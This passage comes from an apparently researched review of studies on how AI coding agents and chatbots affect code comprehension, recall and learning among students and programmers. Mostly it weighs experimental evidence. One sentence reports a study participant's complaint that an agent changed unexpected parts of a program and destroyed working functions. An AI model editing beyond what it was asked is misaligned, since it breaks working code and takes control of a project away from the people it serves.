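Of the 27 agent users, 25 copied requirements from the task description into at least one prompt, and such prompts made up almost 80 per cent of all prompts. These students averaged 65 per cent on the comprehension questions. The nine who at least once translated a requirement into technical terms, such as by naming the HTML tag they wanted, averaged 74 per cent, although their quiz scores were about the same. A student who can name the right tag has already done part of the thinking, but may also have known more about this task than a general quiz could measure.

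Even the students who reviewed the agent's edits file by file scored lower than the average chatbot user, although they had done better on the background quiz. It is therefore doubtful that reviewing an agent's edits can replace writing code.

Agent users whose JavaScript had fewer lines and fewer comments also had higher comprehension scores, but several students wrote that comments had helped them extend the game. Both can be true, since a comment can help someone find where to add a feature without reading the code around it. Balepur and colleagues treat all these patterns as exploratory.

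Students knew they understood their code less well when they used the agent, and their ratings of their own understanding matched their scores fairly well, but they still preferred the agent. Even the chatbot users, rating ways of working on future tasks from 1 to 5, gave the agent 3.9, the chatbot 2.7 and no AI 1.9. One agent user wrote, "I didn't have to think at all." Telling people that agents reduce understanding may not change much, since these students already knew and didn't mind.

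### Understanding a program and having a skill

Understanding a program is different from having a transferable skill, and a programmer can have either without the other. Someone who understands their own game program can find the function that draws the board and explain what it does, while someone with a transferable skill can write such a function for a different game. A professional who has written hundreds of these functions may not recognise the one an agent just wrote. A novice may remember every line of a program but be unable to write it again.

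Balepur and colleagues measured understanding. Their extension task comes closer to testing skill, but students worked on the same game and could still use an AI. The researchers could have used the background quiz to test learning. They took two questions of each type from LinkedIn's skill quizzes and gave each student only one, which left the other for a later test, but they gave the quiz only once.

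Still, a student who can't say what a function in their own program is for has probably not learned how to write it. This inference is weaker for these experienced students than for beginners, because many of them may already have known how to write the function.

### Repairing an app after building it with AI

Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, tested unaided performance more directly, and with less experienced people. The 78 participants were students or recent bootcamp graduates who knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, the library they had to use. They had 90 minutes to build a course-scheduling app. One group worked without AI. The other two used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI that could merge generated code into their files with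 one click. One of these two groups also had to explain each block of code before the editor would accept it.

Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI for everyone and put a bug in each app by removing the word `await` from commands that saved data, along with the code that undid a failed change. A course would seem to be added, then vanish when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to fix the bug.

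| Group (26 people each) | App score | Time spent building | Fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65% | 88 min | 69% |
| Unrestricted AI | 92% | 48 min | 23% |
| AI with required explanations | 89% | 65 min | 62% |

The gap between the first two groups is 46 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 22 to 70. Even a gap of 22 points would matter to anyone maintaining an app. The six people in the unrestricted group who fixed the bug had asked for an average of 4.2 explanations while building, compared with 0.4 among those who failed. Stronger programmers may simply ask more questions. But Sankaranarayanan assigned the explanation requirement at random, and the group with the requirement did much better, which makes it more likely that explaining, or at least slowing down, helped.

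The test may have favoured people who worked by hand. They had spent nearly twice as long with their code, and their apps were less complete, so they may have had less to search through. Everyone also had to repair the app they had just built, though they did so alone. Fixing a bug in someone else's React project would have been a better test of transferable skill.

### Weaker evidence from unfamiliar and self-written code

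Other experiments found smaller differences or none. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines, first without GitHub Copilot and then with it. They completed more with Copilot, but their scores on questions about the application didn't change significantly (p = 0.59).

This doesn't show that Copilot was harmless. Everyone used it second, after half an hour with the same application, so one would expect them to understand the application better by then. Copilot could have prevented that improvement, or they could have been tired. Students who understood more also returned 4.7 times as often as the others to code they had just written, though again they chose to do so.

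*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports that an experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues with 21 people also found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig ran their own experiment with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java by hand and another with a chat assistant. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces, and in code the participant had never seen, and asked participants to find them without help.

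| Code | Errors found | Typical time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 33 s |
| Produced with the assistant | 80% | 42 s |
| Never seen before | 67% | 87 s |

Participants understood AI-assisted code much better than a stranger's code, and only somewhat less well than their own. They said they had remembered the original line for 59 per cent of the errors they found in their own code and 34 per cent of those they found in the assisted code. Those who copied more of the assistant's code, or pasted more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find errors.

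On tasks this small, the assistant's benefits seem to outweigh its drawbacks. It saved about ten minutes of programming and added about 30 seconds of searching, although people also missed more errors. However, people using a chat assistant put the code in place themselves, while an agent does this for them, so the result for agents could be closer to that for unseen code.

All of these researchers tested people in the same session as the task. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested recall again two days later. They analysed results from 55 computer science students who had solved three C programming problems with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89 per cent on the problems, compared with 69 per cent for the search group, but remembered less about the concepts and their own solutions. Immediately afterwards, the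 ChatGPT group scored 41 per cent on recall and the search group 53 per cent. Two days later, the scores were 39 and 52 per cent. The students used a chat assistant, so the same may not be true of agents that edit code.

### What vibe coders learn

Some of the students in Balepur and colleagues' study read the agent's edits. Vibe coders don't read the edits, so they probably learn less about programming, but the research on this is mostly surveys and observation.

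Some people vibe code to learn. In *From Prompting to Verification*, novices agreed more strongly than non-developers that they used it to explore new programming languages or frameworks. Non-developers valued it mainly because it let them build things they otherwise couldn't. Gama, Calegario and colleagues (2025), in *Can you feel the vibes?*, observed novices and mixed teams at a one-day event. Participants produced working demonstrations and got better at writing prompts. Prompting is a different skill from programming, however, and the event had no comparison group to show whether participants learned any programming.

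Experienced programmers also lose track of code they haven't written. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh, and 93 per cent agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't explain afterwards. Seniority didn't predict who understood the resulting code. People understood it when they had written it or when it followed conventions their team shared. Shared conventions may therefore help people who work with agents, though beginners don't have any yet.

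Programmers have started to call this loss of understanding "cognitive debt", because someone has to regain that understanding before they can change the software safely. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) quotes a programmer who accepted AI-generated features without review and ended up "getting lost" in their own projects.

Developers can pass most of a task's tests without understanding the solution. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) watched ten experienced developers use Copilot as an agent on an unfamiliar application. For eight of them, success at the task matched their ability to explain the solution. Of the other two, one passed most tests but couldn't explain the solution, and the other passed few but explained it well. The kinds of developer who most often asked the agent to check its work also spent the least time testing it themselves. Ten people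 are too few to show how common any of this is.

It is also unclear whether experts and novices get different things out of vibe coding. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, found many sources addressed to each group but no comparisons that would answer the question. *Vibe Coding* concludes that expertise is essential for vibe coding well, but it studied only people with that expertise.

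### Whether the results apply to newer agents

GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are far weaker than the models behind agents at the end of 2026. A newer model would probably make little difference on a task as small as zic-zac-zoe, because the older models already gave nearly everyone a good game, and people would have much the same reason to skip reading the code. On larger projects, a newer model could make the effect larger or smaller.

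One reason to expect a larger effect is that better agents fail less often. Five of Oertel and colleagues' participants said their own mistakes in the programming task later showed them where to look for errors. Someone whose agent gets everything right has fewer such mistakes to learn from and less reason to open a file. Oertel and colleagues point out that a stronger model reduces the need to correct code or prompt again, which could weaken understanding further.

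Newer agents also produce far more code than a person is likely to read. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) studied 18 pairs of students who built applications in one week in autumn 2026, mostly with the agents Claude Code and Codex. The median project had about 11,000 lines. In a survey answered by 33 of the 36 students, the median student reported reading 30 per cent of the generated code before saving it to the project. Fifty-eight per cent said they couldn't explain any given part of the code to a colleague, and 55 per cent said they couldn't change it without the agent.

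The agents had taken over planning as well as writing code. The course required a written specification for each part of the application to keep students in charge of the decisions, but agents wrote at least 69 per cent of these specifications. In one case, the agent's only instruction was "you can write the spec". Within pairs, the student who had saved more changes to the project tended to feel more ownership of the code but didn't report knowing it any better.

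These numbers come from an unusual assignment, though. The course required 100,000 lines of code, and several students blamed the target and the deadline for not reviewing their code. All three teams that reached the target did so with generated filler that their applications never used. More than half of the students also doubted that they could generally debug an error without help, so their difficulties may have started before this project. The problem isn't entirely new, either. *Explain Your Code* (2026) cites research from before generative AI in which about a third of introductory students with working programs struggled to explain them. Pinto and colleagues also had no group without agents, so they can't determine how much of the problem the agents caused.

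There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. Oertel and colleagues note that a stronger model's code might be easier to follow because it might match what developers expect. One agent user in Balepur and colleagues' study complained that the agent changed unexpected parts of the program and even destroyed working functions. An agent that made smaller, more predictable changes would be easier to keep up with, and Latif and colleagues' findings suggest that one that reliably followed the team's conventions would be too. If people do understand simpler code better, companies could also train agents to write it.

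A faster agent also leaves more time for study. Sankaranarayanan's unrestricted group finished their apps about 40 minutes before the time limit, which was enough time to ask the agent how the save feature worked and try changing it by hand. People who want to learn could do this with any model, and a newer one would probably give them better answers. But the students in Pinto and colleagues' course left most of the code unread, even though they had some of the best agents available.

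Better agents also change how much a lack of understanding matters. A current agent could probably have found the missing `await` in Sankaranarayanan's test, so a programmer who always has an agent available might never notice that they can't fix such a bug themselves. The agent would improve their assisted performance but not their ability to work alone.

None of these studies compared an old agent with a new one on the same task, so the size of the effect with current agents is unknown. The gap is most likely similar on small tasks and larger on big projects, unless people deliberately slow down, because the amount of code an agent can write has grown much faster than the amount a person can read.

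## Students learning to program with AI help

On average, students who learn to program with AI do about as well on later tests as students who learn without it, but results vary widely between studies. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 results from ten studies, with 1,069 participants ranging from school pupils to university students. The pooled effect on exam scores was 0.14 SD in favour of AI (95 per cent confidence interval −0.18 to 0.47), so the true average effect could be a small harm, nothing, or a moderate benefit.

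The interval describes only the average effect, and a teacher who introduces AI into a new course can't count on getting that result. I², the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences rather than chance, was 86 per cent. Maier and colleagues also estimated that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5. If those effects follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of such courses would have an effect between −0.36 and 0.64, and the AI would do harm in roughly four out of ten.

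Whether students could use AI in the exam explains much of the variation. In three of the ten studies, students who had learned with AI could also use it in the exam, and their advantage was 0.76 SD. In the other seven, nobody could use AI in the exam, and the effect was −0.06 SD, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.24. The headline figure of 0.14 mixes assisted with unaided performance, so −0.06 is the better estimate of the effect on learning.

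The same researchers found that AI raised programmers' productivity by 0.33 SD, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58. This effect is statistically significant and the pooled learning effect is not, but their intervals overlap so much that the two averages could be equal. The productivity effect differs more clearly from the effect on unaided exams. The productivity gain also depended on the setting. It was 0.73 SD in laboratory experiments and about zero in open-source projects. Most experiments on learning use the kind of short, self-contained task on which AI saves the most time.

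The evidence behind the learning estimate is weak. Maier and colleagues judged six of the ten studies to have a high or critical risk of bias, and studies with a higher risk tended to report larger effects. All ten appeared between 2023 and 2025, and most used OpenAI's models, so they can't show what students learn with the agents of late 2026.

### Early experiments

One of the ten is a 2023 experiment in which Kazemitabaar and colleagues taught novices Python with or without Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code. According to the review *Teaching with AI* (2025), novices with Codex scored 1.8 times as high in practice as those without it. But Bergh and Vassar note that once Codex was gone, the two groups did not differ significantly in what they retained, either immediately or a week later.

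*The GPT Surprise*, by Nie, Chandak and colleagues, describes a much larger trial that is not among the ten. It took place in Code in Place, a free online programming course that admitted 8,762 students in 2023. The researchers randomised the 5,831 students who were still active after the first week. At the start of the fourth week, they emailed 60 per cent of these students to offer them a chatbot based on GPT-4, set up not to give away homework answers easily. Everyone could take an optional exam soon afterwards.

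Only 14 per cent of the students offered access to the chatbot used it before the exam, but the offer seems to have discouraged some of them from continuing the course. Among students offered access, 44.1 per cent took the exam, compared with 48.4 per cent of the others, and fewer completed their homework. Nie and colleagues suggest that the offer may have reminded students that AI threatened the programming jobs they hoped to get. The drop was largest among people aged 23 to 40, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

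Students who took the exam did about equally well, averaging 87.0 with access and 86.1 without. The researchers then estimated the benefit to those who actually used the chatbot. About a fifth of the exam takers with access had used it. If the offer affected scores only through use of the chatbot, that fifth must account for the whole difference:

0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 points

An analysis that also estimated scores for students who skipped the exam gave an estimate of 6.9 points, but this wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Both estimates rest on a doubtful assumption, because the offer changed who took the exam. If the offer mainly discouraged weaker students from taking it, the average score would have risen even if the chatbot had taught nobody anything.

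*AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) avoided this problem by keeping everyone in a laboratory until the final test. In the first experiment, 107 German university students, most of whom had never used Python, had 45 minutes for 24 short lessons, each with an exercise. Some could use ChatGPT during the lessons. Everyone then answered 20 programming questions without it and earned one euro for each correct answer. Students with ChatGPT solved 5.4 more questions than on a similar test beforehand, and the others solved 4.8 more, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

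The laboratory's computers blocked copying and pasting, which the researchers hadn't intended, so they ran a second experiment with 69 students who could do both. Requests for solutions rose from 42 to 64 per cent of messages, and students with ChatGPT completed 18 exercises on average, compared with 14 for those without it. The ChatGPT group again improved slightly more on the test, by 5.0 questions compared with 4.2, but the difference was again not significant.

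Lehmann and colleagues suspect that two effects cancelled out. In their exploratory analyses, students who asked for solutions covered more topics but understood each one less well, while those who asked for explanations understood topics better but covered no more of them. If so, AI may be worse for learning in ordinary courses than in this experiment, because students who follow a shared syllabus and have AI do their exercises would understand less without covering more topics.

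### Less recall after solving problems with ChatGPT

Bergh and Vassar's comparison of ChatGPT with web search, published in September 2026, found a clearer loss. The 55 students were taking or had just finished their first programming course at the University of New South Wales. They had 30 minutes for the three problems in C. The search group used Google with its AI features turned off.

Afterwards, the students answered ten open questions without seeing their code. Some were about general programming concepts and others about details of the student's own solution. Three markers scored the answers without knowing which group each student was in. The students answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

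| Measure | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming problems | 89% | 69% |
| Time spent on the problems | 16 min | 24 min |
| Recall score immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall score after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Accurately recalled a line of their code, immediately | 48% | 85% |
| The same after 48 hours | 45% | 65% |
| Share of the code they considered their own | 45% | 81% |

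After 48 hours, the gap in recall scores was 0.77 SD, though with groups this small the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. The gap was about as large as on the first quiz, so ChatGPT users seem to have learned less initially rather than forgotten faster. However, taking the first quiz was itself practice in recalling the answers, which may have slowed forgetting in both groups, so the gap after two days might have been different without it.

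The students rated their mental effort after each problem. Both groups found the later problems harder, but effort rose less among ChatGPT users. They spent about six minutes on the last problem, half as long as the other group, and three of them finished it in under a minute.

This makes it hard to tell whether ChatGPT users remembered less because they thought less about the code or because they spent less time with it. Bergh and Vassar didn't adjust for time because ChatGPT was probably the reason these students finished sooner, so adjusting would have removed part of the effect they wanted to measure. That is the right choice for estimating what happens when students get ChatGPT and stop once they are done, but it can't show what would have happened if they had spent the eight minutes they saved studying the solution.

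In the ChatGPT group, 15 students pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted ChatGPT's output, while 14 wrote the code themselves and used it only to check or debug their work. One student asked ChatGPT for questions and hints instead of solutions, but the hints were unhelpful, the conversation became repetitive, and the student ran out of time on the second problem.

### A tutor, ChatGPT and no AI

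In *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026), a Technical University of Munich team led by Patrick Bassner tested whether a more restrained AI would teach students more. The 275 students worked on a programming task. One group used Iris, an AI tutor that gave hints but withheld full solutions, another used ChatGPT without restrictions, and a control group had only ordinary web resources.

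Both AI groups scored higher on the exercise than the control group and felt less frustration and mental load. But they gained no more conceptual knowledge and were no better at understanding code. Only Iris increased students' intrinsic motivation, their interest in the work for its own sake.

In its summary, the university warns that unrestricted AI is a "comfort trap" that hides weaker engagement and less learning. But learning didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the result it reports doesn't support the claim about less learning. Higher motivation might lead students who use Iris to practise more over a semester and so learn more, but an experiment with a single task can't show that.

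The Munich and New South Wales students both did better work with AI, but only the New South Wales students clearly did worse on the tests because of it. Differences between the tests probably explain part of this. The Munich researchers tested concepts and code comprehension, while Bergh and Vassar also tested whether students remembered their own solutions.

Smaller classroom studies add little. In *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (Andleeb, Kantorski and Carver, 2025), two sections of a University of Alabama course, with 27 students between them, took turns using ChatGPT for an assignment. On the first assignment, students with ChatGPT took about 8 minutes, while those without it took about 40. On questions about concepts, ChatGPT users did not do significantly better or worse on the first topic, but they did better on the second. However, students had chosen their own sections, and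 the results for the second assignment conflict. The text reports better code with ChatGPT, but the table shows lower marks for ChatGPT users in four of five categories.

### Over whole courses

A single session can't show whether students get better at using AI with experience. *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed a beginners' Python course at a Japanese university from 2023 to 2025. The 248 participants, almost all first-year students, could use a GPT-based assistant throughout the course, and the researchers classified a sample of their prompts.

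In 2023, 43 per cent of the prompts were requests to write or complete code. In 2024, 8 per cent were, while 52 per cent were requests to check code. In 2025, the most common request was for help with an error message, at 36 per cent, and requests to write or complete code rose to 17 per cent. The students were different each year, so the figures don't show individuals changing their habits. Later students may have had more experience with AI, and the assistant may have become better at handling some kinds of request.

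Grades hardly changed. Assignment scores averaged between 96 and 98 per cent in the three years, compared with 96.5 per cent for 39 students who had taken the course just before AI became common. Final grades were also similar. This is weak evidence that AI did no harm, because students could use AI and resubmit each exercise until it passed. Nearly everyone got nearly full marks, so the assignment scores can't be used to tell who learned more.

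In *AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective* (2026), the same team examined what students in such a course did from one prompt to the next. They analysed 1,290 prompts from the 71 students, out of 166, who had used the assistant at least five times. Two-thirds of the prompts were about debugging, and fewer than 2 per cent asked the assistant to explain or improve code that already worked.

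More than half of the conversations about a task consisted of a single prompt. In about one in eight, students sent at least three debugging requests in a row. These students submitted their code about 12 times per task, compared with about five times in the single-prompt conversations, but got similar scores. Task difficulty, as rated by instructors, didn't explain the difference. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who repeatedly asked the AI to debug their code got the lowest quiz scores. The Japanese students may have had the same problem, but the researchers didn't measure what they could do without the assistant.

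Lehmann and colleagues had a better way to separate the effect of AI from the habits of the students who use it. They followed 113 students through two Python courses at a Dutch university and compared each submitted answer with 50 that ChatGPT had produced for the same question. For each answer identical to one of ChatGPT's, a student's grades on later questions were about 2 percentage points lower.

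Students who are falling behind may copy more, so this comparison alone doesn't show that copying caused the lower grades. The researchers therefore used ChatGPT outages, which interrupted some students' work but not others'. Outages make copying less likely and are unrelated to students' ability, so if the interrupted students later get better grades, copying probably does harm. With this method, each copied answer lowered later grades by 6 points.

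The outages make this stronger evidence of harm than an ordinary comparison between students who copy and those who don't. The size of the effect is hard to believe, though, since it implies that ten copied answers would lower later grades by 60 points. Students could also use ChatGPT on the later questions, so the grades don't measure unaided performance.

### Weaker and stronger students

An average effect near zero could hide gains for some students and losses for others. Lehmann and colleagues report that AI helped students who already knew more and harmed those who knew less. Bergh and Vassar cite earlier studies of programming students that may explain this difference. Capable students questioned the AI's suggestions and combined them with their own ideas, while struggling students were more likely to accept whatever it produced.

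In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 318 university students. In a session of about two hours, 81 of them studied Python and the rest studied game theory. Two-thirds of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4o while they studied and did an assignment. Everyone then took an exam without GPT-4o but with access to the course materials.

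Of the 54 Python students with AI, 28 mostly adopted its answers with little thought of their own. Sixteen usually tried a problem before asking, five mainly checked or questioned the answers, and five didn't use the AI on the assignment. Those who tried first or checked the answers tended to do better in the exam than students without AI, while those who adopted the answers got little or no benefit.

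Students with more prior knowledge were more likely to try first or check. The researchers divided prior knowledge into three levels, and among the Python students with AI, each higher level was associated with an exam score about 2.8 points higher. When they accounted for how students had used the AI, the difference fell to 1.9 points. About a third of the advantage of prior knowledge was therefore linked to better ways of using AI.

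That third isn't necessarily an effect of using AI well, because Yi and colleagues randomly assigned access to AI but not how students used it. Motivated students may try each problem first and also read the course materials more carefully.

A fairer test is whether access to AI, which was assigned at random, raised scores more for stronger students than for weaker ones. The benefit of AI grew by about one point with each step up in prior knowledge in Python, but hardly changed in game theory. Neither result was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that AI widens the gap between stronger and weaker students.

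Few experiments are large enough to show whether AI help affects stronger and weaker students differently. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average effect of 0.5 SD, researchers need about 125 students. To have the same chance of detecting a 0.5 SD difference between the effects on the stronger and weaker halves, they need about 500, because each effect is estimated from only half of the students. Yi and colleagues had 81 students in Python.

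Nie and colleagues had enough students, but few of them used the chatbot. Offering it reduced exam participation by 7.5 points among students with some programming experience, but by only 2 or 3 points among those with the least and the most. In the least developed countries, exam participation was 42 per cent with the offer and 28 per cent without it. Only 180 students came from these countries, and the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. Still, students who have few other sources of help may gain more from an AI, even if they are less well prepared.

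Teachers may not be able to tell from assignments that the gap between weak and strong students is widening. If both groups hand in similar work, as the agent users did in Balepur and colleagues' web-game experiment, the difference will appear only when students work alone.

The large differences in learning between kinds of AI user probably arise in good part because different students choose to use AI in different ways. When Lehmann and colleagues let students copy and paste in their laboratory, students asked for solutions much more often, yet those with ChatGPT still learned no less than those without it. If asking for solutions were as harmful as comparisons between users suggest, the students with ChatGPT should have learned clearly less, although the extra exercises they completed may have made up for some of the harm. But selection is unlikely to explain all of the differences, because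 the study of outages found harm from copying in a comparison that didn't depend on which students chose to copy.

### Recall, reading and writing

The same student can appear to have learned a lot or very little, depending on the test. Suppose that an assignment asks for a function that calculates an average, and a student submits this one:

```python
def average(scores):
    total = 0
    for score in scores:
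        total = total + score
    return total / len(scores)
```

A recall question might ask, without showing the code, what the function does if the list of scores is empty. The function crashes because it tries to divide by zero. A student who wrote the function by hand may have run into this error and remembered it, while one who pasted the code from ChatGPT may never have thought about it.

In a reading question, students see the code and work out, for example, what `average([2, 4])` would return if the last line were indented into the loop. The function would stop after the first score and return 1 instead of 3. Everything the student needs is on the page, so someone who has read plenty of AI-written code may answer correctly without remembering any of it.

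A code-writing question might ask for a function that finds the highest score. The student has to choose a starting value, write the loop and compare the scores without any code to copy. Someone who can follow a loop may still be unable to write one. A student who has practised writing loops may succeed even if they have forgotten the original assignment.

This helps explain why the experiments disagree. Bergh and Vassar found a large loss on questions that relied heavily on recall. Shen and Tamkin found the smallest gap on code reading, and the Munich students understood code about equally well with and without AI. In the web-game experiment, agent users struggled to recognise their own code but predicted the effect of a change as well as chatbot users did.

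So far, tests of writing code haven't consistently shown a large loss, even though people who have AI write their code get less practice. In Lehmann and colleagues' study, students wrote new programs about as well whether or not they had learned with ChatGPT. In Gardella and colleagues' experiment, people rewrote functions slightly less well after working with Copilot than after working with a human partner, but the difference could have been due to chance. Both groups of researchers told participants they could earn money by doing well on the later test, which gave them a reason to study that students don't always have.

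The best test depends on what the student will need to do. Students who want to program without AI need to write code, while those who will mostly supervise an agent need to read code and find mistakes in it. Remembering a particular line matters less for both groups, though poor recall can be an early sign that a student paid little attention.

Maier and colleagues combined exam scores without separating these kinds of question. They checked whether programming language, course length or students' level of education explained the differences between studies, and none did. The type of question might explain some of the remaining variation.

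## Why experiments in other subjects find both gains and losses

Results also vary in other subjects, though on average they are slightly more favourable to AI than in programming. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 experiments in which students learned with or without AI and then took a test alone. The average effect was a gain of 0.19 SD (95 per cent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), compared with −0.06 SD for unaided exams in the programming meta-analysis. Three of the 14 experiments were about programming, and the rest ranged from school maths to dentistry. Individual results ran from a loss of 0.19 SD to a gain of 0.86 SD, so the average is a poor guide to what a particular group of learners can expect.

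### Answers and hints in school maths

The loss of 0.19 SD comes from the trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with Turkish high-school students. Those who had practised maths with plain GPT-4 did 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it than those who had practised without AI. Students who had practised with a version that gave hints did about as well as those without AI (−0.01 SD).

The 17 per cent is relative to the control group's average. Scores in that group had a standard deviation of 27.7 points out of 100, so a loss of 0.19 SD is only about 5 points.

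Both AI groups used the same model, but the hint version had different instructions, including hints written by teachers. Bastani and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so the difference of 0.18 SD between the two groups is good evidence that the form of help matters. But the students with hints did no better in the exam than those without AI, despite practice scores more than twice as high, so the hints seem to have prevented a loss without producing a gain.

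### Undergraduates with equal study time

Contractor and Reyes found a gain with ordinary ChatGPT. In spring 2025, they gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. About half could use AI while they studied and wrote, but nobody could use it in the tests.

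Straight afterwards, the control group answered 56.3 per cent of the test questions correctly, and the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD). A week later, the students took a second, unannounced test. The control group scored 50.0 per cent, and the AI group scored 3.9 points higher (0.21 SD). Everyone also wrote another essay without AI, and the AI group's essays got ratings 0.24 SD higher.

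The gain on the first test is statistically significant, but cheating inflated it. Students who had just been using AI were more likely to look things up during the test. Supervisors caught about 3 per cent of the control group doing so, and access to AI raised that rate by 5.6 percentage points. In a later survey, 1 per cent of the control group admitted using forbidden resources, and access to AI raised that rate by 9.6 percentage points. Contractor and Reyes estimate that the violations account for about a fifth of the gain. When they excluded students who admitted cheating, the effect fell from 0.28 to 0.15 SD.

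The second test is cleaner, because supervisors caught no one breaking the rules and no one admitted to it. But its result is less certain, because a gap that large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time even if AI made no difference.

The researchers also had an assistant read the students' conversations with ChatGPT. Of the students who used it, 46 had it explain things or comment on their work, seven had it do the work, and 20 did both. The seven who had it do the work submitted first essays that were 1.50 SD better than the control group's, but their unaided essays a week later were 0.24 SD worse. The 46 who used it as a tutor wrote unaided essays that were 0.24 SD better than the control group's.

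Seven students are too few to show that delegation lowered test scores. The grouping is also uncertain, since an AI model that labelled the same conversations put 18 students in the delegating group. The students who did both had the largest gain on the first test (0.58 SD), so having ChatGPT write part of an essay didn't necessarily stop them from learning.

Students without AI guessed that using it would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 points, more than six times the actual effect. Those who had been allowed to use AI guessed 3.0 points, which was close to the actual effect.

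### Giving up once the AI is gone

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Grace Liu and colleagues report three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, online participants worked on 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, with each problem and its solution already provided to it, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. The AI group got 57 per cent of these right and the control group 74 per cent. The AI group also skipped 20 per cent of them, and the control group 11 per cent. There was no penalty for wrong answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

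This experiment probably exaggerated the harm. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could meet that minimum by using the AI. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 26 per cent of the control group and 3 per cent of the AI group.

The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points (71 against 77 per cent), or 0.20 SD. The AI group again skipped more problems (10 against 7 per cent), but this difference could easily be due to chance. Even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the gap in the fraction experiments. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, Liu and colleagues report that the AI group again did worse and gave up more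 often.

In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. The three kinds of AI user and the control group had similar pretest scores, which suggests but does not prove that asking for answers caused the loss.

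However, the 37 people who reported not using the AI solved 89 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in the control group, although neither group had any help. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, which a pretest of three easy problems didn't detect. Similarly, the people who asked for answers may have been less able or less motivated to begin with.

### Puzzles, proofs and patents

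In the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, 124 participants put six objects in order using five clues. They worked alone at first, then for 20 minutes with or without access to AI, then alone again. A solved puzzle earned one point. Each request for help revealed the position of one object and deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another. People made 6.7 requests on average with the smaller deduction and 3.3 with the larger one.

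All three groups got faster between the first and last rounds. People without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66, and those with cheap help by 1.32. This order is only weak evidence that help replaced practice, because a gap as large as the one between no help and cheap help would arise by chance in roughly one experiment in five. In the final round, the groups were equally accurate, but people who had received cheap help took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than those who had received none.

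People who worked longer on each puzzle before asking for help improved more, and the number of requests made no further difference. However, participants chose when to ask, so those who waited longer may simply have been more motivated.

Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, studied 153 students in a mathematics course on writing proofs. About half, chosen at random, got access to two AI tools after the first midterm exam, and the rest got access after the second. One tool was a chatbot instructed to give hints. The other commented on a proof only after the student had submitted an attempt. Students with early access scored 2.56 points higher on homework but about the same as the others on the second midterm, which they took without AI. The other students could use ordinary chatbots for their homework, so the comparison may understate any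 effect of AI, good or bad.

Once everyone had access, students who sent 100 more messages to the chatbot scored about 3 points lower in the following exam. Using the feedback tool was not linked to lower scores. Chen and colleagues recommend against using chatbots as tutors, but this goes further than their evidence because students chose how much to use each tool, and less confident students used the chatbot more. Their example conversation does show how a tutor meant to give hints can fail. The student answered its guiding questions with "I don't know, tell me" and then "Tell me the answer", and received more of the proof each time.

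These experiments tested students or online volunteers, who had little reason to care about the skill afterwards. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025) describes a plan for a trial with professionals who would keep using their skills. Autor, an economist at MIT, ran the trial with colleagues at MIT and Google, which hires the law firms involved. Some lawyers got an AI drafting tool for three months and training to use it. In the tests, lawyers had up to four hours to draft parts of a patent from an inventor's notes and correct two other drafts. Raters then scored the work without knowing who had used AI.

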